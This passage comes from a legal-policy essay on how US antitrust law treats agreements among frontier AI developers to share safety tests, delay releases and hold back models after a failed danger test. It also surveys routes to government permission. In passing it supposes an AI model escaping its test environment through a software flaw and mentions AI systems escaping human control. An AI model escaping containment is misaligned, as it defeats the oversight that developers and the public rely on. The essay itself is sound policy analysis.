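This argument justifies the certificate but not a ban on selling without one. If the hospital can see which model has the certificate, it could ignore an uncertified model that A released in week three. To defend the ban, A, B and C would have to show that a bad release by one of them drives customers away from all of them, as the Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. That could happen with AI, but they would need evidence of it, and customers already buy frontier models without any such certificate.

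A, B and C have one advantage over the engineers because they can test a model before they release it, so their agreement can require the tests themselves and leave prices alone. In oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, the society's lawyer agreed that its code covered only structures that nobody tests for safety beforehand. The society therefore tried to protect the public indirectly, by suppressing price competition and hoping that better work would follow.

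### Which private standards courts accept

Courts usually accept private safety standards. They can approve a good standard for its effect on competition, because it helps customers compare products and trust unfamiliar sellers. Their acceptance therefore does not show that safety excuses harm to competition.

In the engineers' case, the Court noted in a footnote that courts had upheld some marketing restrictions related to a product's safety, provided they had no anticompetitive effect. The decision it cited concerned a maker of hair products that controlled its own distributors. The footnote therefore gives little support to an agreement among three rivals.

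*Allied Tube*, the case about plastic conduit, shows how companies can abuse the process of setting a standard. The fire-safety association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. One of its expert panels had approved plastic conduit, and the members had to confirm the decision at their annual meeting in 1980. The steel companies brought 230 new members to the meeting and told them where to sit and how to vote. Few of these new members had the documents they needed to follow the discussion. The steel companies won by 394 votes to 390. They had broken none of the association's rules, but they still lost in court.

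The Supreme Court's two conditions are expert judgement on the merits and procedures that keep out biased interests. They matter most for the list of danger tests. Suppose A's models are unusually good at working alone for days, but B's and C's are not. B and C could vote for a danger test that any model fails if it works alone for more than 24 hours. The test would seem reasonable, since such models may well be harder to control, but it would also remove A's main advantage. If outside experts chose the test and published their reasons, a court could tell more easily whether it addressed a real danger.

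It also matters whether customers may ignore the standard. In 1988, a company that made pump rods for oil wells lost a lawsuit against the American Petroleum Institute, which had been slow to certify its product. The appeals court stressed that the institute only gave its opinion, and oil companies remained free to buy uncertified rods. Clause 2 goes further, because it forbids A, B and C from releasing a covered model without the evaluator's confirmation, so even customers willing to take the risk could not buy the model from them.

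### The smog case

Car makers' work on pollution controls shows how cooperation on a worthy aim can go wrong. Time reported that the American manufacturers agreed in 1955 to share patents on devices that reduce exhaust fumes, and that the federal government encouraged them to develop the devices together. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation since 1953 to hold the devices back.

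The companies had a plausible motive. A device made a car more expensive, but the driver who paid for it got almost none of the benefit from cleaner air. If one manufacturer fitted the device early, the others would have to bear the same cost or explain to regulators why they could not, so each was better off if none of them fitted it early.

The case is better evidence of what enforcers feared than of what the car makers did, because nobody proved the conspiracy in court. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded that a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. The companies settled in October 1969 after eight months of negotiation and refused any clause admitting liability. Suits by 22 states and many other plaintiffs also failed, according to Environmental Law Reporter's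 *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). An earlier ruling in those suits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, noted that the plaintiffs were not trying to prove any specific delay.

The settlement made a distinction that would suit AI developers too. *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), a later version of the settlement, barred the companies from agreeing to delay devices or to restrain "individual decisions as to installation dates", but allowed them to continue lawful joint research. Under the same rule, A, B and C could build tests together, but each would decide for itself when to use a better one.

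AI developers who meet to discuss responsible testing could agree on a minimum amount of testing or on a maximum. The European Commission fined German car makers for agreeing to a similar maximum, a limit on how far they would clean diesel exhaust. A court would therefore have good reason to ask which kind of agreement the developers had made.

### When a minimum becomes a maximum

Even developers that sincerely agree on a minimum may treat it as a maximum. Suppose that without an agreement A would test each model for twelve weeks, B for six and C for three, a total of 21 weeks. A accepts the delay because cautious customers reward it. Under an agreement with an eight-week minimum, the evaluator gives all three the same confirmation after eight weeks, and customers stop asking how long each one tested. A has little reason to continue beyond week eight. If all three test for eight weeks, the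 total rises to 24, but A's models get four weeks less than before. If C had bargained the minimum down to five weeks, the total could fall to 15, less than with no agreement.

Other pressures also push A to test less. Its investors may ask why it spends twelve weeks on testing that the rest of the industry does in eight. Its lawyers may advise that meeting the common standard will help show reasonable care if someone sues. A joint hold also gives all three developers a shared interest in easy tests, so B and C may let A know that they would prefer it not to search too hard.

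Clause 1 already requires "at least" eight weeks of testing, so A may test for longer. A better clause would protect the rewards for doing so by stating that each developer may run extra tests, adopt stricter limits and advertise both, and that no developer may discourage another from doing more. The evaluator could also report how many weeks each model spent in testing and which additional tests its developer ran, so that cautious customers could distinguish a model tested for twelve weeks from one tested for eight.

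Clause 4 would also need to change. It sends all test results through the evaluator, which a developer could read as a ban on publishing its own. Such a ban would stop A from competing on safety by showing customers that its model did better. Under the 1982 car judgment, a manufacturer had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer that restricted publicity about research on pollution devices. A, B and C could avoid the problem by agreeing that each may publish its own results once its model is on sale.

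Such a clause would help in court because it lets the companies compete on safety above the minimum. But it would not prevent a private understanding that nobody will go above eight weeks, and a judge would look at what the companies did. If A's tests fell from twelve weeks to eight in the month the agreement began and stayed there, the clause would do little to help the companies' defense.

### Catastrophic harm to outsiders

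The Supreme Court's confidence in competition depends on buyers choosing among the offers available to them, but someone killed by an AI-designed virus may never have bought an AI product. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses triggered by a failed test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. No court appears to have decided this question.

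The engineers' case involved outsiders too. People who drive over a bridge do not choose the engineer, and the Court acknowledged that defective products can harm "the public at large", but it still refused to make an exception. A, B and C could reply that other laws already protected the public from bad engineers. States licensed engineers, usually after four years of practical experience and a written exam, so the Court could reject the society's rule without leaving the public unprotected. Frontier models face much less regulation. A plaintiff would answer that Congress, not the companies that earn money from the product, should fill any gap in the law.

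The smog litigation also counts against treating harm to outsiders as an antitrust matter. In a complaint filed with the U.S. Supreme Court, a group of states alleged that a conspiracy among car makers had damaged their citizens' health and welfare. The trial judge in the related suits objected in 1973 that the claims were unrelated to the purpose of the antitrust laws. If antitrust law gives so little weight to the harm an agreement does to public health, it is hard to see why it should give much weight to the protection an agreement offers.

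Judges would also struggle to measure the benefit. In the earlier example, the agreement cost subscribers $600 million. Suppose it also reduced the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. A reduction of one in a thousand would be worth $1 billion on average, which is more than the cost, but a reduction of one in ten thousand would be worth only $100 million. Nobody can currently tell these cases apart with any confidence, so the result would depend on which expert the judge believed. One expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought such balancing was beyond the competence of the antitrust agencies and warned that accepting one benefit unrelated to competition would invite many others.

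On the other hand, if courts could never consider catastrophe, A, B and C would each have to decide alone whether to wait, even if they could show that releasing their models early would probably kill a million people. Few judges would be comfortable ordering the releases to go ahead, and they would probably find a way around the rule, for example by declining to issue an injunction. But with a danger so obvious, each developer would also have strong reasons to wait without an agreement. The defence matters more when the danger is serious but uncertain, and the precedents are against it there. Catastrophic risk seems more likely to persuade a court to hear the companies' justification than to accept it.

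### Judging the eight-week minimum

The engineers' society also argued that its rule affected only the timing of competition, since clients could bargain over the fee once they had chosen an engineer. The Court answered that bargaining with one seller is no substitute for competition among several. A, B and C have a better version of this argument, because after eight weeks their models compete directly for every customer.

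However, clause 1 imposes the same eight weeks on a modest new model and on one with alarming new abilities. The engineers' rule had a similar fault. The Court objected that it applied equally to simple and complicated projects, and to inexperienced and sophisticated clients. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist wanted to leave open whether courts could ever weigh benefits other than competition when judging a profession's rules, but they still voted against the society because its rule was much too broad.

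If the agreed tests take only three of the eight weeks, safety is not a good defence for the other five. A, B and C could argue only that they would be tempted to hurry without a fixed period, and that argument failed in 1978. The defence would be credible if real testing filled the eight weeks, as suggested earlier, especially if customers could see the results. As written, clause 1 would probably fail even before a judge who took AI risk seriously.

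### Judging the joint hold

Like the dentists' rule, Clause 3 is an agreement among competitors to withhold something their customers want, but it has much stronger factual support. The dentists could not identify a single patient whom the insurers' practice had harmed, whereas a hold begins only after a model has failed a test for a specific danger.

A's failure gives some reason to suspect B's model, but a court would want evidence about B's model itself. Under clause 3 as written, B may have to wait months for a fix without anyone producing that evidence, so the clause would probably be unlawful. With the ten-day retest suggested earlier, B's model would stay on hold only if it failed too, and the clause would work much like an ordinary safety standard. It would fit the conditions in *Allied Tube* if independent experts had chosen the test.

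A plaintiff could still propose a less restrictive alternative, in which the evaluator warns B and C about the danger and lets each decide whether to release. B would then have to weigh the risk that victims could sue it for ignoring the warning. A, B and C would reply that a company would still be tempted to release while the others wait, despite the warning. This is true and is the main reason for the clause, but it is uncomfortably close to saying that competition itself is the danger. They would do better to argue that the hold lasts only ten days, covers only models with a comparable ability and ends as soon as a model passes. Those limits give the joint hold a better safety defence than the eight-week minimum, though a cautious lawyer would still want the government's view before the companies signed it.

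## Permission available under existing US law

A, B and C can try to reduce their antitrust risk before anyone sues. The Justice Department reviews some business plans in advance, the FTC has a similar procedure, and two older statutes give limited protection to rivals that work together. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave frontier companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably right for shared testing, but much less so for a promise to hold back a product.

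### How a business review works

The Department of Justice's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* sets out how a company can ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter. Applicants write to the head of the Division, who may refuse to consider the request. The Division reviews only proposed conduct, so A, B and C would have to apply before putting their agreement into effect. The letter covers only those who joined the request. The shared evaluator should therefore join it too, and D could not rely on the letter if it joined the agreement a year later.

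Applicants have to disclose everything relevant, including complete copies of the contract and a detailed account of any accompanying oral understanding. The Division can demand more information and investigate on its own. For joint ventures and information exchanges, the two most common subjects, the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what applicants can send at the start if they want a faster answer. A, B and C would have to give their market shares, name their ten largest customers, and identify companies that could enter the market within a year or two. They would also send a sample of the information they planned to exchange and any internal documents that discuss whether the plan is legal.

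If these papers are enough, the department tries to answer within 60 to 90 days, though it calls this a target, not a deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), the Division used to take three to six months, and staff shortages could now make it slower. Advice that took six months would be useless to a developer asking about one model, but the delay matters less for a contract that will govern many releases.

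According to the law firm White & Case, the Division usually gives one of three answers. It may say that it does not presently intend to sue, decline to state its intentions, or warn that it will sue if the applicants go ahead.

A, B and C can withdraw the request at any time, and would probably want to if the Division's staff seemed hostile. But by then they would have given the Division a full account of an agreement its staff disliked, and the Division may keep the documents and use them for any government purpose.

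The request stays confidential only until the Division answers. The Division then puts the request and its reply in a public file, and adds the supporting information within thirty days. Applicants can ask it to delay publishing particular documents if they show that disclosure would hurt them, for example by revealing their plans to competitors.

### What a favourable letter leaves open

A favourable letter states only the Division's intentions on the day it is written, and the Division can still sue later. Still, the letters have been fairly dependable on the most serious risk, criminal prosecution. The Justice Department states in its procedure that when applicants disclosed everything, it has never criminally prosecuted conduct it had said it would not challenge, but it makes no such claim about civil cases.

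The letter does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote their shares, received a favourable letter in 1987. Florida's attorney general sued ISS under state antitrust law in November 2025, while the letter was still in force, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance For Proxy Advisory Industry*.

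The Justice Department then withdrew the letter on 5 August 2026. Its announcement, *Justice Department Withdraws Business Review Letter Issued to Proxy Advisory Firm*, explained that ISS had promised in 1987 not to advise on companies' operations but now did so. It added that the industry had been new in 1987, whereas ISS and one rival now controlled more than 90 per cent of it. The department had reopened the business review letter programme only four weeks earlier. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, by the Skadden partners Lent and Schwartz (2026), uses the two events to show the value and limits of such letters.

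ISS kept its letter for 39 years before losing it. A, B and C might be protected for far less time, because a letter covers only the facts the applicants described. If their request described only twelve danger tests and the evaluator later added a thirteenth for an ability nobody had foreseen, the letter would not cover the new test. They could reduce this problem by asking the Division to review the procedure for changing the list as well as the list itself.

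A letter signed by one head of the Division also might not reflect the views of the next, and the leadership changed more than once in 2026. The Division's head left in February, Omeed Assefi was acting head that spring, and Stanley Woodward was in charge by September. President Trump had meanwhile nominated Adam Candeub for the post, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

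Even so, a favourable letter would make a federal lawsuit unlikely in the near term and almost remove the fear of prison. A judge in a private case might also find the Division's reasoning persuasive. But consumers like those who sued over the alleged slowdown could still seek treble damages, and they could read the contract in the public file.

### Letters on cyberattacks and the pandemic

On 2 October 2014 the Division told CyberPoint International that it would not challenge the company's plan to run a platform called TruSTAR. According to the Department of Justice (2014), members would share data about threats and attacks and develop remedies together. The National Law Review notes that this was the first letter since the department and the FTC had issued general guidance on such sharing less than six months earlier.

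TruSTAR is a good precedent for a system in which Ash warns Birch about a jailbreak, because the platform was meant to spread warnings and remedies. Its members had not promised to stop selling anything after receiving a warning, so it is a poor precedent for clause 3.

The Division can also work much faster than usual. On 24 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to try to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the information they needed. On 4 April, the Division issued a letter clearing a plan by medical suppliers who were working with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the health department to distribute protective equipment and medicine. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, which describes the letter, cautioned that it rested on its particular facts and did not approve pandemic cooperation in general. The Division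 issued nine letters that year, after receiving fewer than five requests a year over the previous decade.

AI developers could ask for a similar fast track, and the Division showed during the pandemic that it can provide one if it thinks lives depend on it. Otherwise the comparison doesn't help them much, because the suppliers were working with government agencies to get more masks to hospitals sooner. A, B and C want approval to release a product later, and no agency has asked them to.

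### Advisory opinions from the FTC

The FTC answers similar questions in advisory opinions. Its commissioners handle requests that raise new legal questions or are of wide public interest, and its staff handle the others. A request about the example agreement would probably go to the commissioners. The FTC ordinarily turns away hypothetical questions, questions that would take extensive investigation to answer, and questions about conduct that it or another agency is already investigating.

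An opinion from the FTC's commissioners is stronger than a business review letter in one respect. The commissioners can revoke the opinion, but the FTC's rules then bar it from proceeding against a company for what the company did in good faith reliance on it. This protection applies only if the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly once the FTC tells it about the revocation. The Justice Department's procedure gives applicants no such assurance for civil cases, and neither does an opinion from FTC staff.

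Developers A, B and C could not easily get answers from both the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. An archived Department of Justice manual describes an arrangement under which each agency seeks the other's clearance when it receives a request like theirs. This makes contradictory answers less likely, but it means that applicants in practice deal with one agency.

Developers would probably get a more favorable response from the Justice Department than from the FTC. When AI companies began asking for antitrust relief in September 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", Mondaq reports. He meant that large companies would use the rules to keep smaller ones out. Although an FTC opinion would not be an exemption, Ferguson would presumably raise the same concern about an agreement that covers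 most of the market.

### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

The agencies can also tell every company at once how they will judge a type of conduct. In a statement published in April 2014, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Their main reason was that such information is usually very technical and quite unlike prices, output or business plans.

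A jailbreak warning fits that description, but news that developer A's next model has failed a danger test does not, because developer B would also learn that the model will be late.

When the Department of Justice announced the 2014 statement, it described the agencies' general test, which is whether an agreement makes companies more able or more willing to raise prices or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. Sharing the jailbreak should improve quality without reducing output, service or innovation. An agreement to delay a release may also improve quality, but it keeps a product off the market in the meantime, so the agencies would have to examine the agreement much more closely than the sharing.

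Threat data also has firmer protection. Felstead cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted the exchange of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures from antitrust law. He sees some merit in the argument that the exemption already covers certain research shared between AI laboratories, but thinks it too uncertain to rely on. Another reason for caution is that Congress wrote the law to expire in 2025 unless renewed. The law could not plausibly be read to cover a promise about release dates.

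### The collaboration guidelines and the 2026 inquiry

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included two safe harbors, called "safety zones". Under one, the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. The other covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could carry out similar research. Neither protected the kinds of agreement that courts condemn under the per se rule.

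The guidelines would have done little for A, B and C because they hold most of the market. If there are about five frontier developers, an agreement among three of them leaves only two others, so their joint research would also fall outside the second safety zone. The guidelines would still have shown the companies how the agencies reasoned about collaborations outside the safety zones.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), they considered the guidelines outdated. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The newsletter aicentral reported in *The “Safety” Cartel* that he later complained it had "left millions of businesses in the dark". His hostility to an AI exemption therefore does not mean he opposes guidance.

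On 23 February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* suggested that the guidelines address modern concerns such as pricing software. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and said AI is a field where collaboration is especially valuable. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which campaigns for lighter regulation, asked for clear safe harbors for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed a market-share threshold of 25 per cent for joint research, according to aicentral.

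A 25 per cent threshold would exclude A, B and C just as the old 20 per cent threshold did. Market-share thresholds suit AI safety badly, because an agreement that covers only a small part of the market leaves out most of the dangerous models. A safe harbor defined by subject, in this case AI safety, would avoid that problem. Its value to A, B and C would depend on how the agencies defined it, since they could easily protect joint testing and warnings but leave out every agreement to wait.

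In the spring, the Justice Department seemed interested in clarifying its guidance on collaborations. *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (Eichelberger, 2026) reported in March that Assefi, the department's antitrust chief, considered clear and stable guidance a critical part of enforcement and said the department might bring back the old guidelines. In April, he said he was open to "creative solutions" for AI but was also watching the industry for unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The comment period closed in May. As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have replaced the old guidelines.

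Most of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce would welcome guidance and oppose an exemption. One preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. That flexibility is a drawback for a company about to sign a contract lasting several years, because the agencies could withdraw the guidance it relied on, as they did with the 2000 guidelines.

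Guidance also cannot change the law, so the agencies could not overrule a court that read the engineers' case as ruling out safety as a defence. The agencies can promise not to sue, and they can explain why a particular kind of testing helps competition, which a judge might find convincing.

### The research and production act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint ventures protection that also applies to lawsuits by private plaintiffs and states. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993.

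Under the Act, a court must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. The members can notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their names and the venture's aims within 90 days of signing, and the government then publishes this information. After that, anyone who sues over conduct described in the notice can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. The same limit applies to claims under state antitrust law. If a plaintiff loses a frivolous case, the court can order the plaintiff to pay the members' legal fees.

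Felstead notes that the Act covers experimenting, testing prototypes, and collecting and exchanging research information. A, B and C could therefore set up a venture to invent better danger tests, run them on trial models and pay for the evaluator's research. They do not need permission first, and they could get the reduced damages by filing a notification, without waiting for an official to decide.

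But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how the members market or supply their own products, with a few exceptions, such as for goods the venture itself makes. Clauses 1 and 3 impose such restrictions. In the earlier example, subscribers lost $600 million and could recover $1.8 billion. The Act would reduce that to $600 million if the loss had come from protected research, but it came from the delay in releasing models, so the companies would still owe $1.8 billion.

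A venture's members also have to keep their protected and unprotected work separate. If researchers from A and B meet to improve a test for hacking ability, and then discuss which of their next models should wait for it, the Act covers only their work on the test.

### Protection for standards bodies

In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop standards. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason too, and the organisations are liable only for actual damages if they file a notification. The protection covers writing a standard and using it to assess whether products comply, so it could apply to a list of safety tests and to the evaluator's check that a developer ran them.

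To qualify, an organisation must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow fair procedures, hear appeals and work by consensus. Three developers writing the tests on their own would not meet these conditions. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed in 2026 could meet them if it gave real influence to smaller developers such as Cohere, and to customers and independent scientists. Sharing influence in this way would also address part of Cohere's complaint about a cartel.

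The amendments protect the organisation much better than its members. Congress expressly kept ordinary liability for companies that take part in setting a standard and stand to benefit directly from it. In a case like *Allied Tube*, the fire-safety association might have limited the damages it owed, but the steel companies that packed its meeting would not have.

The standard must also be voluntary. A body could publish an eight-week minimum and certify models that met it. If A, B and C separately promised one another never to sell an uncertified model, that promise would be a contract among competitors, and the Act would not protect it.

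### Voluntary agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could in principle cover all five clauses. The Act lets the government direct industry towards defence needs. Section 708 lets the President, or an official acting for him, bring competitors together to make a "voluntary agreement" if conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

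The government has to start the process. The sponsoring agency announces and chairs the meetings, and antitrust officials can attend. The agency then certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that the same purpose could not reasonably be achieved through an agreement with less effect on competition or without any agreement. An approved agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can extend it.

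Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, whether a government or a private plaintiff brings them. They can still be sued, and they have to prove that their conduct fell within the agreement. They lose the defence if they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. Even with these limits, the defence is much stronger protection than any business review letter offers.

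FEMA sponsored such an agreement in August 2020 for making and distributing medical supplies. The Maritime Administration has long used another to arrange commercial ships for the military. Both helped the government obtain more of what it needed in an emergency. Section 708 does not require an agreement to increase supply, but using one to keep products off the market would be new.

Clause 3 is the best candidate. If A's model can break into the control systems of a power grid, and B has a comparable model, an official could plausibly find a threat to critical infrastructure and sponsor a hold. Clause 1 is harder to justify, because the Attorney General would struggle to find that only a fixed eight-week hold, and no milder measure, would be enough.

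Clause 5 raises a practical difficulty because the statute calls the scheme voluntary, and A might therefore insist on a right to leave at any time. A could then avoid any penalty by leaving the day before an early release. To prevent this, the sponsor would need to require several months' notice, or make members stay until the evaluator had dealt with any model already under test.

Section 708 also gives the government great influence over the agreement. An administration that dislikes delay could refuse to sponsor an agreement, and one that wants early military access to a model could require that access in return for its sponsorship. This route offers A, B and C the strongest legal protection, but they would have the least control over what they signed.

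### The Justice Department's offer

On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a limited waiver, Woodward, who was also the Justice Department's third-ranking official, offered to meet frontier laboratories. According to Perfil, he added that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement for new threats from AI.

His offer is consistent with an earlier one by Dina Kallay, a deputy in the Division. In a speech on 8 July, published as *The Innovation Dance*, she reopened the business review programme, which had been inactive since 2021. Morrison Foerster reports that she gave companies an "open invitation" to apply. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Division under President Biden, also thinks legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption, because the law does not forbid it.

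These signs are encouraging for joint testing, but a meeting gives the companies no protection. Under the Division's rules, they may rely only on a signed letter, not on what an official says aloud. An updated version of the 2014 statement would probably cover attacks and vulnerabilities, which are the easier issues.

No business review request on AI safety, or letter answering one, was public by early December. The Division publishes a request only when it answers, so an application from the autumn could still be pending. A company hoping for the broad exemption Law360 described might not want to seek a letter in the meantime, since a refusal would be public and would weaken its case. Perhaps no company has an agreement specific enough to submit.

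### Which route fits which clause

| Route | What it could cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Clauses 2 and 4, perhaps clause 3 with a ten-day retest, and a reasonable penalty for breaking any of these | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| FTC advisory opinion | The same clauses | The same, and the FTC's chairman is sceptical |
| 2014 statement, or an update | Warnings and fixes passed on under clauses 3 and 4 | No promise to delay a release |
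| Research and production act: joint venture | Joint work on the tests, and the research data exchanged for it | Clauses 1 and 3, and any penalty that enforces them |
| Research and production act: standards body | Writing the tests and certifying models under clause 2 | Developers on the body keep full liability |
| Section 708 | Potentially every clause, most plausibly clause 3 | Needs a government sponsor and a defence purpose |

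The companies could combine these routes by developing the tests in a notified joint venture, having an open standards body adopt them, and asking the Division for a letter on the promise to use them. Less of their conduct would then depend on the letter. If the Division later withdrew the letter, the joint research could continue, and any damages arising from it would still be limited.

### A request for the example agreement

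A, B and C would do best to fix clause 1 of their contract before they apply, because the Division reviews what applicants propose and they can't expect it to redesign the clause for them. The request below drops the fixed eight weeks and lets a developer release a model once the evaluator confirms that the agreed tests are complete. The agreement still prevents undercutting, because no member can gain time by skipping a test.

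1. **Applicants.** A, B, C and the evaluator apply together. They give their market shares and name D and any other developer that could reach the frontier within two years.
2. **Conduct.** No developer will release a covered model before the evaluator confirms that the agreed tests are complete. If a model fails a listed danger test, the others hold comparable models for up to ten days while they take the same test. A model that passes can go on sale, and one that fails stays on hold until it passes. A developer that breaks these rules pays the penalty.
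3. **Independence.** Each developer decides what to build, when to start testing, what to charge and when to launch a model that has passed. Each may test for longer than the others and advertise the fact.
4. **Information.** The request includes a sample of the evaluator's notice after a failed test. It names the test and gives no scores, prices or launch dates.
5. **Benefits.** The applicants show that customers cannot see how well a developer tested a model, and that the agreed tests find serious faults which shorter ones miss.
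6. **Safeguards.** Outside experts choose the tests and publish their reasons, and D can use the evaluator at the same price as the members.
7. **Documents.** The applicants attach the contracts, their business plans, and an account of every oral understanding about testing or releases.
8. **Question.** Does the Division presently intend to challenge this conduct?

The fifth item needs the most careful drafting because it has to avoid the argument the engineers lost with and justify both the certificate and the promise not to sell uncertified models.

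The seventh item could require damaging disclosures. Suppose an executive at A told a counterpart at B over dinner that neither company would launch before March. The applicants would have to disclose that conversation, and it would go into the public file, where it would help consumers suing the industry. If the applicants left it out, the letter would rest on a false account, and they could no longer count on the Division's record of not prosecuting applicants who had disclosed everything.

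The Division would probably accept the test list and the evaluator if the safeguards were real. Its approval of the hold is much less certain. When it withdrew the ISS letter, the department repeated that its safe harbor for passive investors does not protect shareholders who push competing companies to cut output across a market. It had taken that position in a 2025 case about investors accused of discouraging coal production. A hold on a model that has failed a specific test is far narrower than a market-wide cut, but the Division is wary of output cuts made for a social aim.

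A cautious group might therefore apply in two stages. The first request would cover the tests, the evaluator and the limits on information, and leave each developer free to decide what to do after a rival's failure. After a year, the evaluator would know how often comparable models fail the same danger test. If B's models usually failed when A's did, the companies could cite that record in a second request for the ten-day hold. Otherwise, they would have little reason to ask for it.

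## New exemptions and legal testing requirements

A business review letter would leave A, B and C open to lawsuits from consumers and states, and Section 708 would make them depend on a government sponsor. Congress could instead pass an antitrust exemption that lets them promise one another to wait, or require the testing by law so that they no longer need the promise.

### What Amodei asked for

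In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes a footnote in which he wrote more loosely of "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

The phrase "certain kinds" is vague, and others have described the request differently. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes it as permission to coordinate on safety measures. Miller reads it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Law360 reported in October that AI companies, which its summary did not name, had requested a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

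It matters which of these Congress has in mind. Suppose A wants to tell B one of the following:

- A's model escaped from a test environment through a particular software flaw.
- A's next model has failed a danger test and will be late.
- A will test for eight weeks if B does the same.

A waiver for safety conversations would clearly cover the warning about the software flaw. It would probably also cover A's disclosure of the failed test, at least if A described only what the test found. The offer to test for eight weeks is also a conversation about safety, but once B accepts, the two companies have an agreement. A waiver limited to conversations might therefore let them negotiate an agreement they could not lawfully carry out.

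Amodei's other suggestion, government mediation, could avoid some of this. Each company could separately tell an official how long it needs to test, and the official could then publish a recommended minimum, so the companies would not exchange promises. But if each company accepted the minimum only because it knew the others would, the official's role would resemble that of the cinema manager in *Interstate Circuit*.

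A full waiver would also need Congress, since the agencies' promises do not bind consumers or states.

### The 2015 act as a model

The obvious model for a safety waiver is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which already exempts exchanges about cyberattacks from antitrust law. It covers technical warnings, such as the address of a server that attackers are using, and lets companies help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. Unlike the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement, it also protects companies from private antitrust suits over these exchanges.

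The act also lists conduct that it does not permit, including price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". A product's release date is clearly future competitive planning, so the same wording would not protect an agreement on testing time even if Congress extended it to every danger from AI. A's news that its model had failed a danger test would be a borderline case, because the finding is technical but implies a delay in release, which is commercial.

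Another weakness is that the act is temporary. It lapsed when its original term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few months and later extended it only to 30 September 2026, so a company that wants to rely on it has to check whether Congress has renewed it again. A company can stop sending warnings during a lapse and resume afterwards, but it would be much harder for A, B and C to suspend a contract covering many releases each time the act lapsed.

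### The Banks and Schiff proposal

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would settle how antitrust law applies to "the sharing of artificial intelligence frontier model risks". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the bill would let AI companies exchange information on three subjects: AI systems that escape human control, biological and cyber dangers, and Chinese companies that try to extract data.

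The bill's main additions to the 2015 act are loss of control and biology. These are close to what the Frontier Model Forum's members already agreed to share in 2025, so the bill would mostly make existing exchanges legally safer and perhaps fuller. That would be useful, since the Forum's director testified that members had avoided discussing some of these subjects.

The bill's supporters describe it as protecting slightly more than the exchange of information. In statements published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Morgan Reed of the Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group, said that it would protect "information sharing and coordination around AI-specific threats". He added that its safeguards limit the protection to good-faith security work and do not excuse anticompetitive conduct. Two companies that jointly trace an attacker would be doing the kind of security work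 he describes. A plaintiff would argue that an agreement to keep finished products off the market for eight weeks is anticompetitive conduct that the bill does not excuse.

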